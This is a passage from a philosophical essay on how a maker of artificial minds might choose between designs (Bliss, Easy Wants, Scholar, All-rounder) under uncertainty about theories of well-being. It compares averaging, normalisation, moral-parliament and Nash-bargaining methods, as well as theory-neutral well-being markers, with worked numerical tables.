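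MacAskill and colleagues add a case in which an agent cannot tell which kind of uncertainty she has. Sophie is certain that she must not eat a person, in the moral sense, but does not know whether chickens are persons. She has no idea whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which capacities make something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, it could be extremely important for her to find out which she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre. A maker who doubts whether a Bliss mind is doing well could easily be in her position, unsure whether the doubt is about what the mind feels or about whether feeling is enough.

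### What the book says about well-being

Most of *Moral Uncertainty* is about moral theories in general, but three passages concern theories of well-being. In the first, Charlie firmly believes in hedonism but gives significant credence to objective-list theory. He can plug into the experience machine, which would make his life a little more pleasant but deprive him of real achievement and friendship. MacAskill and colleagues think that, in a sense, he should refuse even if hedonism is true.

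In the second, Rebecca gives equal credence to hedonism and to a theory on which a good life is one of self-realisation. She can choose a decadent life with hardly any self-realisation, a life of secluded study with hardly any pleasure, or a middle path that gives up one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. They think she clearly should take the middle path.

Both verdicts favour hedging, but Charlie gives up only a little pleasure by hedging, and Rebecca loses almost nothing on either theory. All-rounder gives up about two thirds of the best available score on both hedonism and objective-list theory. With the maker's credences, a design that scored the same on every theory would have to score above 0.49 to beat Scholar. Charlie and Rebecca are also choosing for themselves. If Rebecca gambled on pleasure and lost, she would have nobody else to answer to, whereas a maker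 who gambles with a created mind would.

According to the third passage, someone who is uncertain between the theories has a reason to promote objective goods, because some theories count knowledge or the appreciation of beauty as good in itself, others count it as neutral, and none holds that it makes a life worse in itself. This works well when promoting these goods doesn't mean giving up others. If the maker could give a Bliss mind some knowledge without reducing its pleasure, weighing the theories would favour doing so, and so would the conjunctive floor. But when resources are limited and more knowledge means less pleasure, the maker has to know how much a unit of one is worth in units of the other.

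### The choice of scale

The averages above depend on an assumption about that exchange rate. The best achievable life scores 1 on every theory, so adding the scores treats the best life on hedonism, the best on preference theory and the best on objective-list theory as equally good. None of the three theories implies that these lives are equally good.

Suppose instead that a unit of preference welfare is worth three times as much. The averages become 0.55 for Bliss, 0.825 for Easy Wants, 0.69 for Scholar and 0.5625 for All-rounder, so the maker builds Easy Wants. The choice changes once the multiplier passes 2.1. For hedonistic welfare, a multiplier of only about 1.12 is enough for the maker to choose Bliss.

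All-rounder cannot have the highest average at any exchange rate. If the maker picked Bliss, Easy Wants or Scholar at random, with equal chances, the expected scores would be 0.40 on hedonism, 0.53 on preference theory and 0.37 on objective-list theory, all higher than All-rounder's. The lottery therefore has a higher average than All-rounder whatever the credences and scales, and at least one of the three designs must do at least as well as the lottery.

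Two theories can be put on a common scale by matching them at something they agree on, but the scale depends on what is matched. Hedonism and an objective list that includes pleasure both count an hour of pleasure as good. If that hour is worth the same on both, objective-list theory has everything at stake that hedonism does, plus knowledge and friendship, so it will tend to dominate. If the best lives are worth the same on both, an hour of pleasure is worth less on objective-list theory. MacAskill and colleagues describe the same difficulty in population ethics. If total and average utilitarianism agree about a world with one person in it, the total view decides almost every real choice, and if they agree about a world with an enormous population, the average view does.

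They still think that some intertheoretic comparisons are true. The philosopher James Hudson offered pleasure and self-realisation as an example of two values that obviously could not be compared. They built Rebecca's case from his example to show that people do have intuitions about how the two compare, at least when the case is extreme enough. They explain how such comparisons can be true by likening choiceworthiness to mass. Just as we can ask whether everything in the universe could have been twice as heavy, they think we can ask whether everything that matters on a theory could have mattered twice as much. Each answer is a separate theory, and the maker should divide their credence among these theories. A maker could split the credence in preference theory between the original version and the tripled one, and would build Easy Wants if the tripled one got more than 55 per cent of it.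 But people would have to settle that percentage with the same intuitions and arguments they use for any other question in ethics, so someone with no intuitions about this question would get little help.

### Giving each theory the same influence

When theories are incomparable, a maker can still use a statistical method to put them on one scale. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad, so that every theory has the same range. He defended this as fair competition between theories, but a theory can't be treated unfairly. Andrew Sepielli objected that the choice of range was arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the distance from the average option to the best one.

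MacAskill and colleagues agree with Lockhart that if there is no fact about which theory has more at stake, the decision procedure should not favour any of them. Each should have influence only in proportion to its credence, which they call "equal say". But they argue that the range is a bad measure of influence because it depends only on the two extreme options. On an absolutist theory, which sorts acts into the permitted and the forbidden, every option is at one extreme or the other. Equalising ranges can then make a lie as bad on that theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on a bounded form of utilitarianism. It would follow that someone with even a 0.000001 per cent credence in absolutism should not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family.

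They prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of the options' scores from their mean. To do this, one subtracts a theory's mean score from each of its scores and divides by the standard deviation. Their first argument is that a theory on which all options are equally good has no influence, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from that state. Their second is that equalising variance is the only method on which a tiny increase in credence, starting from complete uncertainty, is worth the same on every theory.

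A theory may also rank options without measuring the distances between them. An objective list, for example, might imply that Scholar is better than All-rounder but not by how much. They recommend the Borda Rule for such theories. An option scores one point for each option below it and loses one for each option above it, and the maker weights each theory's totals by its credence in that theory.

The table applies each method to the four designs. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

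| Method | Bliss | Easy Wants | Scholar | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best lives equally good | 0.45 | 0.325 | **0.49** | 0.3625 |
| Preference welfare tripled | 0.55 | **0.825** | 0.69 | 0.5625 |
| Equal ranges | 0.40 | 0.285 | **0.4125** | 0.296 |
| Equal variances | 0.09 | −0.13 | **0.18** | −0.14 |
| Borda Rule | −0.60 | −0.40 | 0.25 | **0.75** |

The Borda Rule picks All-rounder because it ignores that All-rounder is a distant second on hedonism and on objective-list theory. A maker who knows the distances therefore has a reason to distrust the result, and MacAskill and colleagues advise against ignoring such information. But a maker who can only rank the designs would have an argument for All-rounder that does not rely on a minimum. Rosenqvist wonders whether the default view needs this extension, and suggests that people instead revise merely ordinal theories until the default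 view can handle them.

The normalised results also depend on which designs the maker happens to consider. Suppose we add Dupe, a fairly happy mind whose companions deceive it all its life, with 0.5 on hedonism, 0.5 on preference theory and −1.0 on objective-list theory. Nobody would choose Dupe, but it spreads the objective-list scores so widely that the normalised difference between Scholar and Bliss on that theory shrinks, and the maker now builds Bliss whether the scores are normalised by range or by variance. Under the conjunctive floor, adding Dupe changes no verdict on the other designs. Normalising over all conceivable designs would avoid the problem, but then nobody could do the calculation. The authors prefer to use only the options at hand, "though we are not confident".

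### When averaging produces a floor by itself

So far the maker has counted only the mind's well-being. But if the mind has a claim to a decent minimum, as Archard's argument about birthrights suggests, then denying it that minimum is a wrong in addition to the loss of well-being, and also belongs in the calculation of choiceworthiness. Suppose a design that falls below 0.3 on the true theory receives a penalty *k*, in that theory's units. The expected penalty is *k* multiplied by the total credence in theories on which the design falls below 0.3. *Moral Uncertainty* doesn't propose this penalty or its size, but the method can include it.

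The average for Bliss is then 0.45 − 0.60*k*, for Easy Wants 0.325 − 0.75*k* and for Scholar 0.49 − 0.40*k*. All-rounder never falls short, so its average stays at 0.3625. It overtakes Bliss when *k* passes about 0.15 and Scholar when *k* passes about 0.32. Above 0.32, a maker who averages builds the same design as one who follows the conjunctive floor.

A penalty of 0.32 is slightly more than the minimum itself, so the maker would have to think that failing to provide the minimum, however narrowly, is a little worse than lowering a mind's welfare from 0.3 to neutral. People who believe in a strong duty to created minds may well accept this.

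The penalty needed to secure a theory's minimum rises as credence in that theory falls. Suppose the credences are 0.10 in hedonism, 0.30 in preference theory and 0.60 in objective-list theory. Scholar's average before the penalty is 0.73 and All-rounder's is 0.365. Scholar falls short only on hedonism, so *k* has to exceed 3.65 before All-rounder wins. Missing the minimum would then have to be more than three times as bad as the difference between the best possible life and a neutral one. A floor that comes from averaging weakens gradually as a theory becomes less credible, whereas the conjunctive floor has a sharp cut-off at the plausibility bar.

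An aversion to risk has a similar effect. MacAskill and colleagues say they are open to Lara Buchak's risk-weighted version of expected utility theory, if it is the right way to deal with uncertainty about facts. Her theory starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the function is the square of the probability, Scholar's value is 0.1 + 0.60² × 0.3 + 0.35² × 0.6, or about 0.28. Bliss gets about 0.21, Easy Wants 0.16 and All-rounder 0.35. So a fairly risk-averse maker would choose All-rounder even without a penalty. But this approach sets no minimum either, so a good enough gamble would still rank above All-rounder.

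### Small credences and huge stakes

Averaging takes the stakes into account, so a theory that the maker thinks is almost certainly false can determine the choice. Suppose the maker has a credence of 0.50 in hedonism, 0.49 in objective-list theory and 0.01 in preference theory. If a unit of preference welfare is worth more than about 74 times a unit on the other theories, the maker builds Easy Wants, even though it scores only 0.1 on each of the two theories that together have 99 per cent of the credence. Philosophers call this swamping or fanaticism.

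The method breaks down when the stakes are infinite. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie and has a tiny credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. If he counts that theory, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is minus infinity. But he should also have some credence in a theory on which letting ten people die is infinitely wrong, so no option has a defined value. They argue that giving such theories no credence would be overconfident. Their main reply is that uncertainty about facts leads to the same problem, since nobody should be certain that there is no infinitely good heaven, and whatever solves it there will probably solve it here. They also suggest that absolutist theories might only rank options, in which case the Borda Rule would apply and keep them from overriding the other theories.

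Equalising ranges or variances also prevents finite swamping, because multiplying all of a theory's scores by 74 or by a million has no effect after normalisation. But a theory on which the stakes really are enormous then gets no extra weight.

A conjunctive floor with a very low plausibility bar also gives improbable theories influence, but as a veto. With a bar of 0.01, the floor would rule out Bliss in the example above, which scores only 0.2 on preference theory. It would not require the maker to build Easy Wants, and raising the stakes on preference theory would make no difference once a design reached the minimum. Averaging can push the maker all the way to the design that is best on an improbable theory, however badly it scores on the others. But a veto doesn't need high stakes. If no affordable design could reach the minimum on a theory with a credence of 0.01, the floor would block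 every design, even if very little were at stake on that theory, while a maker who averaged would ignore it. If the penalty *k* were infinite and there were no bar, the two problems would merge, since almost any design falls below the minimum on some strange theory to which the maker gives a little credence. How to count theories is therefore a serious question for the conjunctive floor, as it was for My Favourite Theory.

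### Whether the analogy with facts holds

Some philosophers reject both positions. On their view, as Makins (2025) describes it in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, one ought to do whatever the true moral theory implies, regardless of one's credences. If hedonism is true, the maker ought to build Bliss, however unsure they are. MacAskill and colleagues can accept this sense of "ought", but their point about Charlie is that there is another, relative to what a person has reason to believe. A maker who has to pick a design this year can act only on the second. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, considers the further worry that people may also be uncertain about how to act under moral uncertainty. A maker torn between averaging and the conjunctive floor is in this position, and a rule for choosing between the two would be open to the same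 doubt.

Makins accepts the analogy but thinks its defenders have applied it badly. One problem he lists is that many moral views do not assign numbers to options, and the Ten Commandments do not even rank them. The other two are the lack of a common scale and swamping. He attributes all three to the standard method, which takes its numbers from the moral theories and leaves out the agent's desires, even though decision theory is about how people can best achieve their own ends. He proposes that agents ask how much they would desire an option if a given theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. A person can answer this even about the Ten Commandments, and the answers share a scale because they are all one person's desires.

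Under this proposal, the desires of a mind's maker would set the exchange rate between pleasure, preferences and knowledge. They would also set *k*, the penalty for leaving a mind below the minimum, according to how much the maker would dislike doing so. Makins intends the desires to be a compromise between moral commitment and self-interest. That is reasonable when people are deciding how much of their own money to give away, but here the maker's self-interest would help determine how much the mind's shortfall counts. A company that expected to earn the most from Easy Wants might not care much about the shortfall, and its calculation would then favour the design it already wanted to sell.

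## Letting the theories bargain

Makins takes the exchange rate between pleasure, satisfied preferences and knowledge from the maker's own desires. A maker who doesn't want to trust those desires could drop the exchange rate and ask what convinced supporters of the three theories would agree to build. People with different values often reach agreements without first working out how much one person's satisfaction is worth in terms of another's.

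### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested a way to do this in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), about work he was doing with Toby Ord. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Bostrom called this a kind of metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right. Its appeal is that a small group of delegates can still win on the issues they care about most by giving way on others. Someone with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in utilitarianism might live selfishly but give part of their income to research on existential risks.

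In an ordinary vote, a bloc of 51 delegates out of 100 could ignore the rest. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour the same arrangement because it encourages compromise. If delegates believe that even a few votes give an option a chance, a majority that dislikes the option has a reason to offer the option's supporters concessions.

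Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10 per cent that all animals count and 20 per cent that eating pork is always wrong. Her favourite theory recommends pork pie, and linguine with clams is the dish most likely to be permissible. They think her parliament would probably settle on lentil curry, which many delegates would not choose first but none would strongly oppose.

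The delegates would not choose All-rounder, even though it looks like the lentil curry among the four designs. The maker's credences give the parliament 40 hedonists, 25 preference theorists and 35 list theorists. If they all vote for their favourite designs, they expect a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of Bliss, 25 per cent of Easy Wants and 35 per cent of Scholar. The lottery's expected score is 0.46 on hedonism, 0.47 on preference theory and 0.375 on objective-list theory. All-rounder scores only 0.35, 0.4 and 0.35, so all three groups would lose by agreeing to it. No other deal would benefit all of them either, so they vote for their favourites, Bliss gets the most votes, and the maker builds it.

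This outcome depends on the delegates not knowing that the largest bloc would win. If the preference theorists knew, they would vote for Scholar, which scores 0.4 on their theory, to avoid Bliss, which scores 0.2, and Scholar would win by 60 votes to 40. If the delegates instead voted on two designs at a time, All-rounder would beat each of the others, though it would beat Scholar only by 40 to 35, with the preference theorists indifferent. Newberry and Ord describe the parliament as a family of possible methods, and they consider it a major defect that pairwise votes can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

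### The Nash product

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, set voting aside and use the standard formula from the economics of bargaining, the Nash bargaining solution. It needs a fallback, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. Let *d*ᵢ be the fallback's score on theory *i*, with *w*ᵢ(*x*) and *p*ᵢ standing as before for the well-being that design *x* gives its subject on that theory and for the maker's credence in it. The bargainers choose the design with the highest Nash product:

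*N*(*x*) = (*w*₁(*x*) − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*w*₂(*x*) − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × (*w*₃(*x*) − *d*₃)^*p*₃

Only designs at least as good as the fallback on every theory are eligible. The simpler version leaves out the exponents, which gives every party equal weight. As Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) explain in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Nash showed that this is the only solution that satisfies four conditions. Changing the scale of one party's scores makes no difference; no available alternative is better for some party and worse for none; parties in identical positions do equally well; and removing an option the parties would not have chosen does not change their choice.

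The formula avoids two problems with rival methods. If the maker multiplies all the scores on preference theory by a million, every product grows by the same factor and the ranking stays the same, so the maker doesn't need to know how scores on one theory compare with scores on another. If the maker splits a credence of 0.4 in hedonism evenly between two identical copies of the theory, the products don't change, because x^0.2 × x^0.2 = x^0.4.

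But Greaves points out in the slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* that the method is "near-silent" if the person has any credence in a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. A maker might give some credence to the view that no artificial mind has any well-being. On that view every design would score the same as the fallback, so every product would have a factor of zero and all the designs would tie. A human bargainer who did not care about the outcome would stay away, so the maker presumably has to leave such views out.

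The talk of theories bargaining is, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say, only metaphorical, so no fact settles what would happen if the delegates failed to agree. One possible fallback is neutral. The delegates know that without a deal the maker will build a mind whose life is neither good nor bad on any theory, or will build nothing, if that also counts as zero. With a neutral fallback and one design for all minds, the products are:

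| Design | Equal weights | Weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 0 | 0 |
| Easy Wants | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Scholar | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| All-rounder | **0.049** | **0.36** |

The bargainers choose All-rounder in both columns, and so would a maker who followed the conjunctive floor. Bliss gets zero because, on objective-list theory, it does no better than the fallback.

The agreement with the floor is partly luck. If Scholar's hedonism score rose from 0.1 to 0.13, its product with equal weights would be 0.052, and the bargainers would choose it although 0.13 is far below the minimum of 0.3. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains over the fallback. A logarithm drops steeply as the gain approaches zero, so a very low score on one theory greatly reduces the average, but a high enough score on another can make up for it as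 long as the low score is above the fallback.

A maker could use that limit to reconstruct the conjunctive floor by setting the fallback at 0.3 on every theory. Only designs that reach 0.3 on all of them would then be eligible, and the Nash product would choose among those designs, which the floor cannot do by itself. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not suggest this fallback. Bargaining itself gives no reason why the delegates should be entitled to it, so the maker would still have to argue that each mind is owed that much.

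### What happens if the delegates cannot agree

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several natural fallbacks, including the neutral option of doing nothing. Another fallback is the worst score that any available design gets on each theory, which here is 0.1 on hedonism, 0.2 on preference theory and 0 on objective-list theory. All-rounder wins again because it is the only design that scores above this fallback on all three theories.

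A third fallback is a lottery in which each theory's favourite design wins with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. Greaves uses it in her slides, and Kaczmarek and colleagues reach something similar from a market model. In their model, each theory's representative owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to credence, or holds a lottery ticket if the choice cannot be divided, and makes a deal only if the deal is better than acting alone. No representative would trade a ticket for All-rounder, since the lottery is better on every theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open whether, without a deal, the maker should run the lottery or choose the design most likely to win it, which is Bliss. They say they disagree among themselves about how plausible the randomising version is.

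The choice between All-rounder and Bliss depends on the fallback. The neutral fallback helps All-rounder because it gives the delegates no reason to hold out.

Even with the neutral fallback, bargaining selects All-rounder only if the maker has to choose a single design outright. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that any lottery over the available options is also an option. The lottery with chances of 40, 25 and 35 per cent beats All-rounder, with a credence-weighted product of 0.43 compared with 0.36. They count this sort of verdict against the method. Someone torn between a charity for the poor and a charity for animals may want to split a donation, but would probably be less happy to flip a coin for the whole amount. The Nash product treats splitting the donation and flipping the coin as equally good. In 2019 they tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version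 of averaging. In the version published in 2024, they call the comparison an open question.

### Dividing the population

A maker who plans to create a thousand minds can divide them among the designs instead of holding a lottery. Kaczmarek and colleagues think donors who are unsure which theory is right should usually divide their money this way, giving the best charity under each theory a share that matches their credence in that theory. The same policy here would produce 400 Bliss minds, 250 Easy Wants minds and 350 Scholars. The table compares this mix with a thousand All-rounders.

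| Theory | Average score, divided population | Average score, all All-rounders | Minds below 0.3 in the divided population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.46 | 0.35 | 600 |
| Preference theory | 0.47 | 0.40 | 400 |
| Objective-list theory | 0.375 | 0.35 | 650 |

The divided population has a higher average, and so a higher total, than a thousand All-rounders on every theory. Hedonists, preference theorists and list theorists would therefore all prefer it if they cared only about totals. No other mix of the four designs would be better on every theory, because any other mix has a lower average on at least one.

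Yet no mind in the divided population meets the conjunctive floor, and at least 400 minds miss the minimum whichever theory is true. If the maker built only Scholars, there would be a 60 per cent chance that all of them were above the minimum, but also a risk that every mind fell short. Dividing the population avoids that risk.

So if only totals matter, specialisation can do better than the floor. A defender of the floor therefore has to appeal to what the maker owes each mind, which the maker cannot provide by benefiting other minds.

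If the maker assigns the designs at random, the draw arguably decides which mind comes into existence, so nobody faces the draw or could benefit from its good odds. Even if one individual could receive any of the three designs, and so had better prospects than an All-rounder on all three theories, its chance of missing the minimum would be at least 40 per cent whichever theory is true.

The number of minds affects the bargain but not which designs pass the floor. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call a more general version of this the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. If she takes the choices separately, the Nash solution is to flip a coin for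 each. If she takes them together, she should let two die and fund work on extinction, which scores 9 out of 10 on both theories. To Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, any choice about how much to consider at once seems arbitrary, short of planning a whole life in one go.

Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now, so Jenny's options include all four combinations. That is reasonable for Jenny, but a company that could plan a thousand minds in one decision would then have the divided population among its options, while a hobbyist making a single mind would not.

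### Hybrid goods

The divided population beats All-rounder because All-rounder reaches only about a third of the best possible score on each theory. A design that scored higher on each theory might beat the divided population. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about whether people with different values could reach a very good future together, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "hybrid good" for a single use of resources that scores high on several theories at once. In their example, a hedonist who cares only about bliss and a list theorist who cares mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise, instead of dividing the resources.

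A simple case shows how good a hybrid has to be. Suppose there are *n* theories, each with a pure specialist, a design that scores 1 on that theory and 0 on all the others. If each theory gets an equal share of the resources, a fraction 1/*n* of the minds are specialists for any given theory, and the average score on that theory is 1/*n*. If the maker spends everything on a hybrid that scores *h* on every theory, the average is *h*. Supporters of every theory therefore prefer the hybrid if and only if

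*h* > 1/*n*.

The Nash product with a neutral fallback and equal weights gives the same answer, since *h*ⁿ is greater than (1/*n*)ⁿ exactly when *h* is greater than 1/*n*. Giving the specialists unequal shares cannot raise their product, because the product of shares that add up to 1 is highest when they are equal.

With two theories the hybrid has to score above 0.5, and with three, above about 0.33. If the shares follow credence, it has to score above the largest share to be acceptable on every theory, so a maker with a credence of 0.40 in hedonism would need *h* above 0.40. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt that fits this, two options score 1 on one theory and 0 on the other, a third scores 0.7 on both, and the third wins whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

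All-rounder's lowest score, 0.35, would be just enough to beat an equal division between the three specialists if each scored only on the theory it was designed for. But Scholar also scores 0.4 on preference theory, and Bliss scores 0.2 on it. An equal division therefore beats All-rounder on every theory, as the lottery with equal chances did. The more specialists score on theories they weren't designed for, the higher a hybrid has to score to compete with them.

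A hybrid can pass the 1/*n* test and still fall below the floor. With ten theories, a hybrid that scores 0.15 on all of them beats an equal division between pure specialists, but every hybrid mind is below a minimum of 0.3.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that hybrids will often do well when people value resources linearly, so that twice the resources always produce twice the value. If the best use of resources on each theory is very specific, a compromise is unlikely to achieve much more on either theory than if each side had used its own resources separately. In terms of the simple case, *h* would be small. For example, the most efficient way to produce pleasure might be a state of undifferentiated bliss with few meaningful preferences, and adding wisdom to it would use up resources and might spoil the bliss.

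They add that people with similar values may have less to gain from compromise than people with very different ones. For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, so no single act of worship serves both. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. By the same reasoning, two hedonists who disagree about which experience is best might find it harder to design a mind together than a hedonist and a list theorist would.

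These doubts count against hybrids that aim to be nearly the best on every theory. They matter less for a decent minimum, since a mind can reach 0.3 on a theory even if it is far from the best use of resources according to that theory.

### Agreements between people

Moral trade is a deal between people with different moral views who each think the result is an improvement. In an example from the Forethought essay, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about littering, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that Ord had earlier defended such deals between people, and they apply the idea to a single donor, Jane, who is equally torn between total utilitarianism and the view that it is wrong to have children. If she splits her money equally between a fertility programme and contraception, the two gifts cancel out. Both theories imply that malaria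 nets do some good, so she should give everything to those.

The arithmetic would be the same if Jane were two people, but the reasons would differ. Two donors own their money and would each spend it their own way if they failed to agree, so they have a fallback before anyone applies a theory of bargaining. Each also ends up with something they value. Jane has to choose a fallback for her imaginary representatives, and if only one of her theories is true, the other's gains are worth nothing. A theory also cannot consent to a deal or be cheated by one, so it is harder to see why Jane should treat a theory's share as its property.

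Trade between people also differs from one maker's hedging because a view's influence depends on its holders' resources rather than on credence in it. A true theory of well-being that nobody powerful accepts might therefore get nothing. People can also threaten each other. In the Forethought essay, Alice, who does not care about animals, threatens to mistreat them unless Bob gives her resources. She could make the same threat about created minds. A maker hedging alone has no reason to let imaginary delegates make threats.

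Two makers, one a hedonist and the other a list theorist, could agree to build only Bliss minds and Scholars. Both makers might be delighted with the deal, but the minds would have had no part in making it.

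## Stating the minimum in terms that every theory accepts

Makers who disagree about well-being could agree on a test for it instead of on a design. If the test is a single measure, it serves as a compromise currency, which holders of different theories agree to use although none of them thinks it is welfare itself. The maker would set one minimum on that measure and test each mind once instead of three times. The maker's credences in the theories would not matter either, because the measure would be acceptable whichever theory was true.

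Nobody seems to have worked out a measure of well-being for created minds that supporters of different theories could accept. The most detailed proposals for a compromise measure come from philosophers who write about how governments should measure their citizens' well-being.

### Taylor's nine markers

A government that measures well-being by one theory invites objections from everyone who rejects that theory. If it instead combines many measures, as the UK's Office for National Statistics did with 41, it may have no principled reason for including each one. Taylor (2015), in *The markers of wellbeing*, tries to supply that reason. He calls something a marker of well-being if every mainstream theory implies that it is a part of well-being, a reliable cause of it or a reliable sign of it in individual people.

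Theories can accept the same marker of welfare for different reasons. Many objective-list theorists count health as good in itself, while hedonists can accept it because it usually leads to pleasure, and preference theorists because it usually leads to people getting what they want.

Taylor asks only that a marker satisfy mainstream theories, meaning those that are well established and widely held, because few markers, if any, would satisfy every possible theory. He includes hedonism, preference theory, objective-list theory, the view that well-being is a positive attitude to one's own life, and neo-Aristotelian theories, which hold that well-being consists in developing and exercising characteristic human capacities. A marker has to be a cause or sign of well-being most of the time and in a variety of contexts, but it may have exceptions. Religion, for example, tends to raise well-being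 but has lowered it for members of some cults.

He starts his list of markers with happiness and health, because they have the strongest claim on every theory and fit common-sense views of a good life. He then adds others, partly because studies find that they correlate with markers already on the list. The table shows how the three main theories treat his nine markers.

| Marker | Hedonism | Preference theory | Objective-list theory |
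|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Well-being itself | Sign, and widely wanted | Part on some lists, otherwise a sign |
| Health | Cause | Cause, and widely wanted | Part on many lists |
| Life satisfaction | Sign | Sign | Sign |
| Success in central goals | Cause | Part | Part on some lists |
| Supportive relationships | Cause | Cause | Part on some lists |
| Personal development | Cause | Cause | Part on some lists |
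| Leisure | Cause | Cause | Part on some lists |
| Adequate resources | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Rewarding employment | Cause | Cause | Cause |

Hedonists might reject the list because it looks like an objective-list theory. Taylor replies that he isn't claiming that all nine items are good in themselves. He is asking hedonists what, besides pleasure, usually causes or indicates a good life if hedonism is true, and sees no reason for them to refuse to answer. He regards the list as provisional and thinks there may be a case for adding autonomy and self-respect.

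Taylor proposes the markers to measure well-being, not to set a minimum that anyone is owed. To turn them into a welfare floor, a maker would have to decide how much of each is enough. Taylor gives no cut-off even for "adequate" resources, because he expects the right cut-off to vary between societies and individuals.

### Choices, values and all-purpose goods

Other philosophers have proposed different common ground. Daniel Hausman, for example, treats people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, provided they have true beliefs about the alternatives, judge their own good competently and are trying to promote it. He uses platitudes about well-being, rather than a theory of it, to tell when these conditions hold.

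Haybron and Tiberius (2012), in *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy*, defend what they call pragmatic subjectivism, the view that a government should promote what its citizens themselves value for their own lives, whether or not those values are correct. They think headline measures should include subjective well-being, which covers people's feelings and their satisfaction with life, because people value it widely and deeply. They admit that what someone values is often partly indeterminate.

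The proposal makes sense as a way to respect citizens, because the government did not choose their values. But if a maker builds a mind to value polishing glass and then gives it glass to polish, the maker is deferring only to their own decision.

Sam Wren-Lewis suggests that psychological well-being is a primary good, meaning something people need to pursue any conception of a good life. In *From Chance to Choice* (2000), Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler discuss a similar idea, all-purpose goods, in connection with parents who might one day choose their children's genes. These goods are traits and resources that help with nearly any plan of life, such as a good memory. Parents could provide them without deciding which plan is best.

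A maker of minds also acts before there is anyone to consult, so all-purpose goods look promising, but they are useful only to a mind that can turn them into something good for it. Scholar has a good memory and plenty of resources but gets little pleasure from either. A mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist doesn't need a memory to have that wish satisfied.

Kaplow (2007), in *Primary Goods, Capabilities, . . . Or Well-Being?*, raises a more general objection. If a theory is based on several kinds of means, everyone can usually be made better off by departing from what it requires. Suppose a rule gives every mind five units of memory and five of free time. If one mind gets more out of memory and another more out of free time, both would gain from swapping a unit of one for a unit of the other. Kaplow's objection is to means-based measures proposed as ideal theories, so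 a maker could still use all-purpose goods as a rough guide. But if the minds differ greatly, this guide may be far off for many of them.

### Whether a measure can do without a theory

Hersch argues in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* that no measure can avoid the dispute about what well-being is and still be of much use. A successful theory-free account would have to cover well-being as a whole, give policy-makers useful guidance, and not rely on a particular theory of well-being. He thinks every attempt so far has failed to meet at least one of these requirements.

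Wren-Lewis's primary good covers only the psychological side of well-being. Hausman's account gives too little guidance. Its platitudes sometimes justify trusting people's choices and sometimes justify trusting their reported happiness, but they don't settle which to follow when the two point to different policies. Measures do conflict in practice, as in one study of colonoscopies where measures of what patients felt during the procedure diverged from measures based on what they remembered.

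Hersch finds Haybron and Tiberius's account, pragmatic subjectivism, the most promising, but he thinks it faces a dilemma. If a government promotes only health, enjoyment and other things on which all the major theories agree, then any of those theories would lead to the same policies, and pragmatic subjectivism adds nothing. If the government goes further, it needs to know which of people's values concern their own welfare, and when those values are mistaken. Hersch sees no standard for deciding either question without a theory of well-being.

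There are good replies to this, at least for someone who only wants a minimum. Hersch concedes that an account can provide some guidance by showing which policies are clearly ruled out, though he calls this a low bar. That is enough for a welfare floor, which only has to rule designs out. The first half of the dilemma isn't much of a threat either, because a maker who can't tell which theory is true would be glad to find that the minimum is the same on all of them.

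Taylor also has an answer to the third requirement. He calls his approach theory-neutral, and he checks each marker against every mainstream theory instead of trying to do without theories. Hersch himself uses Taylor's idea of a marker in his own proposal. Waiting for philosophers to find the true theory may be hopeless. What Works Wellbeing's *Why public policy for wellbeing needs more than one approach* describes an example from the philosopher Michael Bishop, in which someone is dying at the end of a good life and is satisfied with it. Some theorists think this person's own judgement is what matters, while others find it odd to call a dying person well. Bishop thinks arguing over such intuitions will never settle what well-being is.

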